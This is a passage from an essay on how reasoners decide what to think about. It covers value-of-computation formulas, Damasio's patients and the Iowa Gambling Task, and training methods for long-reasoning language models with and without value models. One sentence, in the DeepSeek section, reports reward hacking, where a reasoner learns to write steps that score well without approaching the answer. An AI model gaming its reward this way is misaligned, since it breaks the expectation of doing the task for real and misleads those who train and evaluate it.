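Simon also had a more demanding ideal. *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003) quotes him describing the full problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs". Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this problem in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, which treats each piece of thinking as an action with benefits and drawbacks. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a student's notes on the book, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take more time than they are worth and those that can't make a difference.

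In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ after c] − maxᵢ μᵢ now − cost(c)

Here μᵢ is the expected utility of action i, so maxᵢ μᵢ is the expected utility of the action that looks best. E is the average over what the computation might reveal. The reasoner runs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a value above zero, it stops thinking and acts.

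*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three options, which we can turn into an evening out. Nadia could see a new play, which is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5 to her. She could hear a band, which is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Or she could stay at home, which is worth exactly 0. On average the play is worth 0 and the band is worth 1, so if she doesn't think any further, she will hear the band. For each show, she can read a review to find out which of the two values is correct, but the time and trouble of reading each review would take 0.2 off the value of her evening.

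- If she reads about the play, there is a 50% chance that she will learn it is worth 1.5 and switch to it. Otherwise she will still hear the band. Her average rises to 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25, so the review is worth 1.25 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.05.
- If she reads about the band, she will go to hear it whatever the review says, because even a poor band is better than staying at home. The review can't change her decision, so it is worth 0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

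She should read about the play. Now suppose a friend offers to cook dinner at her house, so that staying at home is worth 1. She would then stay home if the band's review were bad, and reading that review is worth (0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 1) − 1 − 0.2 = 0.175. The review of the play is still worth 0.05, so she should read the band's review first. If staying at home were worth 2, neither show could beat it, and she shouldn't read anything.

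So a fact about the band can be worth finding out or useless, depending on what is happening at home. Fixed rules of relevance failed because of this kind of dependence on context. A short formula can handle it here, though logic alone can't. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, sums up the advice a reasoner can take from logic as "If it's sound, do it!" Dennett's robot R1D1 followed this advice when it proved that pulling out the wagon wouldn't change the colour of the walls. The proof was sound, but no result about the walls could have changed the robot's plan, so the proof's value was minus the time it took.

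Of all these methods, the value of computation depends most explicitly on the reasoner's goals. The reasoner needs utilities to calculate what a thought is worth, and it must weigh the time spent thinking in the same units. It can use any utilities, but if it were indifferent between all outcomes, it would stop at once because no thought could improve its choice.

### Deciding how long to decide

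Calculating the formula also takes time. If R1D1 had stopped to work out the value of every possible proof before choosing one, the bomb would have gone off before it finished. It could first ask whether those calculations were worth doing, but then it would have to ask whether that question was worth answering, and so on without end.

One common answer is to use a rough version of the formula. The version above is already rough, because it assumes that Nadia will read at most one review. When staying at home is worth 0, it gives the band's review a value of −0.2. But if the band turned out to be poor, she could go on to read about the play, and that possibility raises the value of reading about the band first to 0.0125. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this shortcut recommends another computation, a perfect reasoner would also continue, but that the shortcut sometimes stops too early.

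Another answer is to set the limit in advance. A programmer can test a chess program with different time limits and then fix one, so that the program doesn't have to compute it during a game. Training or natural selection can also set a limit. Doyle distinguishes choosing well by calculating from choosing well without calculating. A traveller with a better-informed companion may do best to copy whatever he does, without weighing the alternatives. Similarly, a stopping rule can be good even if the reasoner following it has never evaluated it.

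Hay and colleagues also show that, on average, a perfect reasoner carries out no more computations than the value of knowing everything divided by the value lost to each computation. If Nadia could learn everything about both shows without that loss, her average would rise from 1 to 1.3125. Dividing this gain of 0.3125 by the 0.2 she loses per review gives about 1.6, so over many such evenings she should average no more than 1.6 reviews.

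This limit holds only on average. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. You can simulate the uncertain option as often as you like, and each simulation takes very little computation. Whenever the simulations have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, you know exactly as much as you did at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is. An unlucky reasoner could continue for a very long time, and use more computation than the decision was worth, without ever making a mistake.

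The regress therefore ends where the regress of contexts did, in something the reasoner does without first deliberating about whether to do it. Whether to call this a "value" is partly a matter of taste. A two-minute time limit isn't a preference between outcomes, though the programmer who chose it presumably preferred some outcomes to others.

### Guidance for whom?

Heylighen is mostly right that good selection in chess, house-hunting and Nadia's evening depends on an objective, but the objective comes from outside the method. A programmer can derive guidance from the objective, as with the straight-line distance to a harbour, or train a network to supply the guidance, as with AlphaZero. With a different objective, she can usually repeat the process and get different guidance. So the need for guidance puts little restriction on the objective, and none of these methods needs a moral one.

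Some of the selection is also based on probability. The most likely chess moves and next words are predictions of what people do. If these predictions counted as values, step 5 of Heylighen's argument would hold, but only in the weak sense that Bostrom has no reason to deny.

### When nobody keeps the score

Heylighen has a good reply, which is that games are a special case. Chess has a fixed list of legal moves, every game ends, and the rules determine who won. Most of life isn't like this. A council planning a new school can't play out the next thirty years a million times and count the wins, and its members may not agree on what a win would be.

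Even a simple purchase can be hard to score. Heylighen imagines a shopper with a list of 24 criteria, such as price, safety, reliability and elegance. She would need a number for how elegant each product is and a weight for elegance relative to safety. He doubts anyone could supply these numbers objectively and thinks a real list would never be complete. Without a final score, we can't train a value function the way AlphaZero's was trained, and we have no utilities to put into the formula for the value of a computation.

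This seriously limits what we can conclude from the game programs. AlphaZero shows that a machine can learn where to look when someone else has defined success exactly and it can practise easily. Its skill at chess doesn't show that a machine could learn this without those conditions. Some open-ended work can be set up in a similar way. A programmer can test whether a piece of software runs, and a mathematician can check a proof, even if nobody can list every possible program or proof in advance. But the council has no such test for whether it has planned a good school.

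For problems like that, a machine will probably have to get its guidance from people, through what they write and do and which answers they prefer. In that sense, Heylighen may well be right that a machine can't cope with the open world without absorbing a great deal of what people value. But using those values as guidance is different from adopting them as ends. Suppose a fraudster wants to win a widower's trust and a nurse wants to comfort him. The two face equally open-ended problems. Neither has a list of legal moves or a reliable score, and both need to sense what he will find kind and when to stop talking. Guidance learned from human writing could help either of them.

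## What does human decision-making show?

A nurse comforting a widower is rarely overwhelmed by all the things she could say. Many psychologists and neuroscientists think people cope with such open-ended problems because feelings and past successes direct their attention. In this research, "values" mostly means whatever guides a person's search through the options, and few of the experiments concern morality.

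### Interrupting a train of thought

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer models of the mind left out emotion, while people think with feeling and with several motives at once. Herbert Simon, who had built some of those models, agreed that this was a gap. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he tried to work out what emotion does for a mind that can attend to only a few things at a time.

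Such a mind can serve many needs by putting them in a queue. A man who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish it before he eats, because hunger sets in long before starvation. But if the curtains catch fire, he has to stop writing at once. Simon therefore thought the mind needs an interrupt, some part that keeps watch while the rest works and can set the current task aside. He listed three kinds of urgent need that can trigger it: sudden events, like the growl that distracts de Sousa's hiker from her lunch, bodily needs such as thirst, and memories that arouse anxiety. He thought this mechanism had the properties we usually ascribe to emotion.

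A task can also end without an interruption. In Simon's account, a person can reach the goal, settle for a result that is good enough, run out of patience and take the best option so far, or get discouraged and give up after trying a set of methods.

A program can have the equivalent of impatience or discouragement without feelings, by using a timer for the first and a count of failed attempts for the second. Simon mentions a program that simulated people memorising syllables and could drop what it was doing when a new syllable appeared. An interrupt requires some ranking of needs, since a fire has to count as more urgent than a letter, but a device can have such a ranking built in without feeling anything, as a smoke alarm does.

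### Elliot, and a man with two dates to choose from

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people who seem to have lost some of this guidance. His best-known patient, called Elliot in *Descartes' Error*, was a husband and father in his thirties with a good job when he developed a brain tumour the size of a small orange. Surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had damaged. Much of the damage was to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

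Elliot still had a superior IQ and an excellent memory. He passed tests that people with frontal damage often fail, such as sorting cards by a rule that changes partway through. But at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance. Or he might stop sorting and read one of them all day. He lost his job, then lost his savings in a venture with a disreputable partner, despite his friends' warnings. He divorced, married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again.

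Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver tested whether Elliot had forgotten how to deal with people. In one problem, somebody has broken a spouse's flowerpot and wants to keep the spouse from getting angry. Elliot thought of as many relevant solutions as healthy people did. In another, a bank teller hands over too much money. Elliot considered the consequences of keeping it more often than healthy people did. He also reasoned at an advanced level about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. After one session in which he produced plenty of workable ideas, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

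Damasio tells another well-known story about a patient with ventromedial damage whom he doesn't name, and nothing in his account identifies this man as Elliot. The man drove to the laboratory on an icy day. A woman ahead of him skidded, braked in panic and slid into a ditch, and he drove calmly over the same patch of ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. He spent the better part of half an hour comparing them, going through his other engagements and even the likely weather. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left. (Retellings, including one by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, tend to give all these troubles to one man.)

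Damasio came to suspect that the trouble was a lack of feeling. Elliot described the collapse of his life without distress, and told the researchers that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. Damasio had by then studied twelve patients with this kind of damage, and all of them combined poor decisions with flat emotions. This pattern suggests that the loss of feeling caused the bad decisions, but doesn't prove it, because an injury can damage two neighbouring systems at once.

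These cases only partly fit Heylighen's argument. He expects a mind without values to be overwhelmed by possibilities, but Elliot came up with a normal number of sensible options and then couldn't choose among them. Elliot also hadn't lost his values in every sense, since he could still reason about right and wrong and say what people ought to do.

The man choosing between two appointment dates couldn't tell when to stop. If the better date would save him ten minutes at most, comparing them for half an hour was a waste of time. A perfectly indifferent reasoner would have taken either date at once. This man kept going because he gave each consideration some weight but had no sense that together they weren't worth the time. Damasio remarks that the rest of us would have tossed a coin or let the other person choose.

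### Gut feelings

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "bodily"). Suppose someone offers a woman a risky investment that could bring a very high return. As she imagines losing her money, her stomach tightens. The feeling "marks" that outcome and draws her attention to it, so she either rejects the investment or examines it more closely. Similarly, a pleasant feeling about a later reward can encourage someone to put up with something hard now, such as medical school.

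People acquire most of these markers by experience, as they learn which situations tend to end badly. Markers can also work without the person noticing them, and the brain can sometimes simulate the body's reaction instead of producing it. Markers reduce the number of options, but the woman still weighs the rest by ordinary reasoning.

Damasio thinks we need this help because a full calculation would overload our memory. He imagines a business owner who could win a valuable client, but the client is her best friend's worst enemy. She has to weigh money against friendship, and both may change over time. If she has five responses, each with four possible outcomes, and she considers each outcome at three dates, she already needs 60 estimates. She would lose track long before she finished unless she wrote them down.

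He proposes this for personal and social decisions, and is more tentative about fields such as mathematics. He also accepts that feelings can mislead. For example, many people are more afraid of flying between two cities than of driving, though driving is far more dangerous.

### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, who worked in Damasio's laboratory, designed a card game to reproduce the patients' failures. Psychologists now call it the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and turns over cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much as possible. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in decks C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the penalties in A and B are much larger, as high as $1,250. In the standard version, the sums for every ten cards are:

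| Decks | Winnings | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

The game stops after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance. Drawing only from decks A and B would lose $2,500, and drawing only from C and D would win $2,500. Players can't take notes, so they have to judge the decks by impression.

Healthy players try all four decks and often prefer A and B at first. Within about thirty cards they move to C and D, and most of them stay there. Patients with ventromedial damage drew more and more from A and B. Halfway through they had run out of money and had to borrow more. Elliot wanted to win and described himself as cautious. By the end he knew which decks were bad, but he had kept choosing them.

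The patients seemed to mind losing. Straight after a penalty, they avoided the deck it came from, just as healthy players did, but they soon went back to it. Damasio concluded that a loss affected them at the time but did not make them wary later.

His team also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Both groups reacted after they won or lost money. As the game went on, healthy players also began to react just before they drew from a bad deck, and this reaction grew stronger. The patients never reacted before drawing. In 1997 Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported an experiment with ten healthy players and six patients, in which the healthy players began making good choices before they knew which strategy was better. This seemed to show that unconscious markers were guiding them.

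Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the broad questions in the 1997 experiment hadn't given players a good chance to say what they knew. They repeated the experiment with healthy players and asked much more specific questions about the decks as the game went on. These players knew far more than the earlier team had assumed, and they reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. If players already know that deck A loses money, we don't need an unconscious marker to explain why they avoid it.

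Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured skin conductance. They added that their theory concerns what happens between knowing something and acting on it, whether or not that process is conscious. This describes Elliot's problem fairly, since he knew which decks were bad. But it means giving up the most striking claim from the 1997 experiment, that healthy people choose well before they know why.

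Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence reviewed the theory in 2006 and found that the evidence for it came largely from this one game. They thought the skin conductance results were ambiguous and saw little evidence that signals from the body cause good choices. A healthy player might sweat because she has already judged the deck to be bad, and Damasio had left open the possibility that the judgement comes first. Other explanations also fit the patients' results. Decks A and B look better at the start, so people who have trouble abandoning a first preference would play badly even if gut feelings played no part.

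These criticisms don't undermine the case histories, because the evidence that Elliot had a superior IQ and ruined his life doesn't come from a card game. Damage to this part of the brain can badly impair someone's decision-making while leaving him able to solve problems on paper. There is also good reason to link this impairment with emotion, since decision-making and emotion were impaired together in all twelve of Damasio's patients. It is much less certain that the impairment comes from a missing signal from the body.

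### What comes to mind?

Elliot could think of plenty of things to do about a broken flowerpot, so something in him still supplied sensible ideas. Most experiments on decision-making can't show what it was, because they give people the options in advance. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out that someone who misses a train has to think of her own ways to pass the time. She won't consider everything she could physically do, such as standing on her head. They suggest that people usually evaluate options to some extent while coming up with them, though this is a conceptual proposal, not an experimental result.

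Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, objected that an earlier account had explained what option generation is but not how it works. He proposed that the mind stores a network of objects, actions and places, and generates options by following the links between them, favouring the stronger ones. On this kind of model, a station might make a traveller think of coffee because the two often go together, whether or not she likes coffee. Prediction would narrow the options, and her preferences would matter only when she chose among them.

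The evidence suggests that both matter from the start. Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman reviewed research from several fields in *How We Know What Not to Think* (2019), and concluded that the actions people consider by default are those that are both likely and generally valuable. Adam Bear and colleagues tested a similar idea in *What Comes to Mind?* (2020). They asked people for the first quantity that came to mind for various everyday activities, such as how much television someone watches. The answers reflected both what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal. In a second experiment, the researchers controlled what participants learned about how common and how good each quantity was. The numbers that later came to mind roughly followed a product:

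P(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(βv(x))

P(x) is the chance that x comes to mind, p(x) is how common x is, v(x) is how good x is, and β is how strongly goodness affects that chance. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If β is zero, P(x) depends only on how common x is.

Suppose people in the traveller's position get a coffee 60% of the time, go for a walk 30% of the time and ring a friend 10% of the time. She thinks the walk and the phone call are better ideas, so each gets a weight of 3, while coffee gets 1. Multiplying each frequency by its weight gives 0.6 for coffee, 0.9 for the walk and 0.3 for the call. Dividing these by their total of 1.8 gives a 33% chance that she thinks of coffee first, 50% for the walk and 17% for the call. AlphaZero's search likewise favours moves that are both probable and promising.

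Morris and colleagues (2021) asked whether the value that brings an option to mind is the same as the value people use to choose. They ran nine experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans. In the basic design, participants first learned that some answers had paid better than others, then faced a new problem to which those payments were irrelevant. The answers that used to pay well still came to mind more often, but participants used the standards of the new problem to choose among the answers they thought of. Similarly, a man who has just had a tooth out might think of steak first, because he has often enjoyed it, and then decide on soup.

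This saves the man effort, because he can store one rough average for steak instead of working out its value every evening, and think carefully about only the few dishes that come to mind. But he can choose only from those few. If the best dish for a sore mouth is one he has never liked much, he may not think of it.

Brain scans show a similar division between appraising options and choosing among them. Shenhav and Karmarkar (2019) asked people either to rate how much they liked a set of products or to choose one, in *Dissociable components of the reward circuit are involved in appraisal versus choice*. Activity in one network of brain regions rose and fell with how much people liked the set as a whole, even when their task was only to choose. Activity in another network depended more on which task they were doing. So people seem to assess their options automatically.

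Moral values can also affect what people consider. In a 2017 study, Phillips and Cushman found that people often treated immoral acts as impossible when they had to answer quickly, but were less likely to do so when they had time to think. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that morality limits a search, but it also shows that people can easily overcome the limit by reflecting.

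### When feelings narrow the choice too far

Schreiber and Hallquist (2026) describe emotions as a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to think about, because emotions affect which actions a person considers. Their article, *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity*, is a review that proposes a theory of why people behave rashly when upset.

In the main example, a woman called Ada is trying to fix her television when she argues with her boyfriend, Darius, about what dessert to take to a dinner. She feels ashamed, and her goal changes from watching her programme to getting rid of the shame. She goes for a walk, which doesn't help. She now considers only ways to feel better, such as drinking, calming herself some other way, or going home to talk. She imagines that if she goes home, they will shout and storm off to separate rooms, but she stops there and doesn't imagine them making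 up afterwards. Then she passes a bar, goes in, and gets drunk.

Suppose the shouting is worth −5 to Ada and making up is worth +12, so going home is worth 7 in total. Drinking is worth 2 tonight and −6 tomorrow, or −4 in total. But if Ada stops each line of thought at its first result, she compares −5 with 2 and chooses the bar. She drops a line of thought because its next step is unpleasant, whereas alpha-beta pruning drops a line only when nothing further along it could change the decision.

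So emotion can narrow a search quickly but leave out the best option. A lack of emotion helped the unnamed patient on the icy road, where the frightened driver ahead of him braked and slid into the ditch.

### Could another kind of mind do without it?

Damasio's patients show that human decision-making relies on a certain part of the brain. But they had lost a part that the rest of their mind had developed to depend on. A machine designed without that part, such as one that used Dennett's cognitive wheels, might not need it.

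Valuation helps with some difficulties that are specific to humans. Simon thought we could process only about seven items at once, and Damasio's business owner loses track of her 60 estimates for much the same reason. A computer could easily store all 60. But valuation also helps with difficulties that affect every finite reasoner. A computer would still have to decide which five responses were worth considering and when to stop refining its estimates.

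Elliot's card playing is Heylighen's best human evidence. Elliot had a clear goal and knew which decks would make him lose, but neither affected which card he drew next. This supports Heylighen's view that values have to affect every step. But that view only requires a goal to be connected to action, and the goal can be as simple as Elliot's, which was to win play money.

The connection doesn't have to be a feeling either. The man on the icy road told Damasio that he had followed the proper procedures for driving on ice and that the drivers who skidded had not. He could follow those rules without fearing the ditch, although whoever worked them out presumably wanted to keep drivers out of it. He had no such rule for choosing between two dates, and he kept comparing them until someone else decided.

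## What do AI systems that reason at length show?

Language models could have the same trouble as the man who couldn't stop comparing two dates. Many now write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, trying an approach, checking it and perhaps starting again. Do they need an internal estimate of how well their reasoning is going? Such an estimate would be a value in the sense of search guidance. It differs from the objective, which in much of their training is simply to get the right answer.

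### Grading only the final answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the best-known recipes for such models. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a language model that had learned to predict text, and trained it further on problems whose answers a program can check. For each question, the training works like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer at the end. It picks words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
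2. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for laying out the attempt correctly, makes no difference to the argument.)
3. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reward r with the rewards of the whole group: A = (r − average) / standard deviation
4. If A is positive, training makes every word of that attempt more likely in future. If A is negative, it makes every word less likely.

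If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If 12 are right, each right attempt scores 0.58 and each wrong one scores −1.73. The rarer result therefore counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Nobody grades the reasoning itself, so if an attempt follows a wrong approach for 3,000 words before finding the right answer, training reinforces the wrong approach too. The method can still work because wrong approaches appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so over many thousands of attempts they become less likely.

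The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised its score to 86.7%. The model also began to check its work and look for alternative approaches, though DeepSeek gave no reward for either. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

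### Adding a signal part-way

A value model is a second network that learns a value function, which estimates the chance that an unfinished attempt will end in the right answer.

Say a value model gives an attempt a 50% chance at the start. After a clever substitution the estimate rises to 70%, after a slip in the arithmetic it falls to 20%, and the final answer is wrong. We can credit each stage with the change in the estimate, which gives +0.2 for the substitution, −0.5 for the slip and −0.2 for the rest. These add up to −0.5, the difference between the actual result and the 50% expected at the start. GRPO would give the whole attempt one negative score, and so discourage the clever substitution as much as the slip. (Value models make mistakes, so real algorithms usually mix these changes with the final result.)

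Engineers can use a value model in two ways. They can use it during training to help assign credit, then remove it before anyone uses the finished model. Or they can keep it and use it to choose between unfinished solutions while the finished model is answering.

### Sutskever's comparison with emotions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, thinks that value functions may do for a machine some of what emotions do for us. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a man with brain damage who felt no emotion, took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Patel then asked him what emotions correspond to in machine learning. Sutskever answered that emotion should be "some kind of a value function thing", but that there was no great analogy because value functions did not play a very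 prominent role at the time. He also gave the example of a teenager learning to drive, who can tell at once that she is driving badly, without waiting for anyone to score her. Sutskever thinks her value function tells her this, but he wasn't sure whether a model could get the same sense from human text.

Later in the interview, Sutskever said that anything you can do with a value function, you can do without one, "just more slowly". This doesn't fit well with the story about the socks. Damasio's patient Elliot had decades of experience before his tumour, so he had already done his learning, but he lost something that helped him use it. Sutskever's remark about speed concerned training, where a value function helps a model learn from fewer attempts. It doesn't show what happens to a mind that has to decide without one.

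The story is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Sutskever describes a man who felt nothing, but Damasio's patients still seemed to mind losing at cards, and their injuries may have damaged more than feeling. Sutskever adds that emotions are useful in many situations because they are relatively simple, perhaps simple enough to map. Yet most people would struggle to explain how envy differs from jealousy. It also isn't clear whether a hunch that an answer is wrong is a feeling or a thought, and if we can't say, studying the patients can't show us which of the two a machine would need.

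### Why DeepSeek did without a value model

DeepSeek had practical reasons for leaving the value model out. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of extra memory and computing power. It must also predict the outcome of an unfinished attempt, which is hard because a model that reasons at length often goes back and contradicts what it wrote earlier. When Patel raised this second objection, Sutskever said it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He granted that the estimate might be difficult to learn, but expected people to use value functions in future, "if not already".

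In a test on a smaller model, DeepSeek-AI compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a value model. The results suggest that the company went without a value model more because of the expense than because using one was impossible. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. The successful setting scores each word by subtracting the value model's prediction at that point from the actual result, without using later predictions in place of the result.

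Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried and abandoned two other ways of judging unfinished reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses DeepSeek-R1 as one of its case studies, explains why. One method scored each step of the reasoning, but it is hard to say what counts as a single step and whether that step is correct. Training a network to do the scoring also creates a risk of reward hacking, because the reasoner can learn to write steps that score well without getting closer to the answer.

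DeepSeek also tried tree search, as in AlphaZero, but found it hard to train the value model that guides the search. Without one, the reasoner could not keep improving through its own searches.

Those failures show only that one team couldn't make the methods work at the time. R1-Zero's success is much stronger evidence, because it shows that a model can learn to solve hard problems through long reasoning without a separate value model and without anyone rating its steps.

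### The same base model, with and without

A separate value model could still produce better reasoners. One way to test this is to train the same model with and without one. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refined training without a value model, and a month later *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) put the value model back. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion adjustable weights, and tested their trained models on the 2024 AIME.

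| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, with a value model | 5 |
| DeepSeek's method, without one | 47 |
| DAPO, without one | 50 |
| VAPO, with one | 60 |
| VAPO, but without preparing the value model first | 11 |
| VAPO, but without extra practice on correct solutions | 54 |

VAPO also matched DAPO's score with 40% fewer training steps. The saving in computing power is smaller, because each VAPO step trains a second network.

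In the ordinary PPO run that scored 5, the value model started as a copy of a network that judged complete answers, so its estimates for unfinished ones were badly off. During training, the language model's responses became shorter until it was answering without reasoning at all. Yue and colleagues fixed this mainly by training the value model on finished attempts before using its estimates to train the language model. Inaccurate estimates of progress can therefore be much worse than having no estimates.

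VAPO differs from ordinary PPO in seven ways, and only three concern the value estimates. Extra practice on correct solutions, for example, could also help a method without a value model. When Yue and colleagues removed this practice, VAPO's lead over DAPO shrank from 10 points to 4. They also compared VAPO with DAPO's published score instead of rerunning DAPO. So the value model probably helped, but we can't credit it with the whole difference.

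### Choosing between unfinished solutions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a value model while another model was answering, which is closer to what Sutskever thinks emotions do for people. They took unfinished solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems, cut off at random points, and had a small model continue each one. They recorded whether the result was right, wrong or still unfinished at the length limit. The value model learned from 2.5 million examples to predict the chance that an unfinished solution would end in the right answer. This method doesn't require a definition of a reasoning step, which was one of DeepSeek's difficulties.

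During the search, the reasoning model extends each unfinished solution in two ways, by up to 4,096 tokens at a time, and the value model picks the more promising extension. At the end the finished solutions vote on the answer, and those with a higher estimated value get more weight. Wang and colleagues tested this on four mathematics competitions with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion weights:

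| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 19.4% |
| Majority vote over 256 attempts | 39.7% |
| The same vote, weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search with the same budget | 45.7% |

The plain vote, which only counts which answer comes up most often, doubled the score of a single attempt. The value model added another 6 points, 3.5 from judging finished solutions and 2.5 from guiding the reasoning part-way. Running it took far less than 1% of the computing power needed to write the solutions.

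Guided search also had a smaller advantage with a better reasoner. With a model of 14 billion weights and a budget of 64 attempts, guided search averaged 61.0% and the plain vote 59.6%. On one of the four competitions, the 2025 AIME, guided search did worse than the plain vote, scoring 59.6% against 67.0%. The value model may have learned which approaches the small model could finish, and so rejected difficult ones that the larger model would have completed.

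### How much more slowly?

Training without a value model (also called a critic) was still common in 2026. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists several recent reasoning systems that use none, and *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes such methods as widely used. However, direct comparisons now often favour the value model.

Shen and colleagues trained a model of 397 billion weights with and without a value model. It averaged 87.3 on five tests with a value model and 85.1 without one. A model of 35 billion weights averaged 80.5 on seven tests with a value model and 76.4 without one. The gap was wider when the 35-billion model made only one attempt per question and so had no other attempts to compare it with. In that setting, two methods without a value model improved for a while and then got worse. Their best averages were 70.4 and 67.4, against 80.9 with a value model. Results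 were mixed among models of 1.5 billion weights.

In most of these experiments, the value model also helped choose the practice questions. If the estimated chance of success on a question is p, the program accepts it with a probability of roughly 4p(1 − p). It almost always accepts a question with a 50% chance, accepts one with a 90% chance about 36% of the time, and rarely accepts one with a 99% chance. The model being trained learns little from questions it nearly always gets right. The 397-billion model didn't use this selection, so its gain of 2.2 points is better evidence that the value model helps assign credit.

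Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain why neither method always wins. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Each update moves the model in some direction, and they ask how well that direction agrees with the one that would improve the reward fastest. On average the agreement is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of attempts behind each update, and ν measures how noisy the method is. The limit c is the agreement the method would reach with unlimited attempts, where 1 is perfect agreement. A value model typically reduces the noise, but relying on its mistaken predictions lowers c, and more attempts can't correct this.

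Suppose a method with a value model has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while one without has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. The method with the value model does better at 100 attempts per update (0.57 against 0.30) but worse at 10,000 (0.80 against 0.95). The two are equal at 1,500.

Value models help most when attempts are scarce, and their advantage fades as attempts become plentiful, so neither method is better overall. Wei and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a model to complete computer tasks by typing commands. With a value model, 128 attempts per update gave results as good as 512 without one, and took an estimated 91 hours on a single graphics processor instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, the two methods performed equally well, but the one without a value model used 18 to 29% less computing power.

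Sutskever's "just more slowly" is about right for these tasks, but the gap can grow enormously as tasks get longer. In a simulation where a program learned to control a pendulum, taking 5 actions per attempt, GRPO with just 4 attempts per update beat a version of PPO that relied heavily on its value model. With 25 actions per attempt, GRPO needed 256 attempts per update to beat that version, and with 200 actions it needed 65,536. In a harder simulation of a running robot, also with 200 actions, versions of PPO that relied less on the value model's predictions were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update.

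No AI system can attempt a month-long project 65,536 times before each update. A value model might let a system learn such work slowly when it otherwise couldn't learn it at all. But a value model also has to learn from results, and these may be as scarce and disputed as they are for a council planning a school.

### When has a model thought enough?

R1-Zero got the same reward for a right answer after 100 tokens as after 30,000, but its responses grew steadily longer during training. When the researchers raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, its accuracy and the length of its responses both jumped, so at least some of the extra reasoning was useful. But Wang and colleagues note that long reasoning is often repetitive and can get stuck in unproductive loops. Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when asked to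 fix that one, it brings back the first.

A model might overthink an easy question because each extra check slightly raises its expected reward. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the model is 99% sure of its answer, and another 1,000 tokens of checking would catch half of any remaining errors. That check raises the expected reward by 0.005, and the next one adds 0.0025. If there is no penalty for length, both checks are worth making. Even for "What is 2 + 3?", there is some tiny chance of error left to remove. If every 1,000 tokens reduced the reward by 0.01, the model should stop at once.

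This problem comes from the objective, which doesn't penalize additional thinking. Even a perfect value model wouldn't solve it, because the model would correctly estimate that each check raises the chance of a right answer.

Training on final answers also prepares a model poorly for questions that have no answer. Suppose someone asks how much Tom spent on apples at 40p each, without saying how many he bought. The best response is to point out that a number is missing. But DeepSeek's mathematics training gave credit for matching a reference answer, so a model got no credit for saying this. It might keep looking for the missing number until it reached the length limit. Wang and colleagues removed unanswerable problems from their data, which is sensible for training on mathematics but gave their value model little chance to learn to recognize such problems.

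A length limit will end any loop. Wang's value model does a little better because it learned from solutions that ran out of space as well as from wrong ones. It can give a lower score to an approach that looks likely to run out of space, and drop it before that happens.

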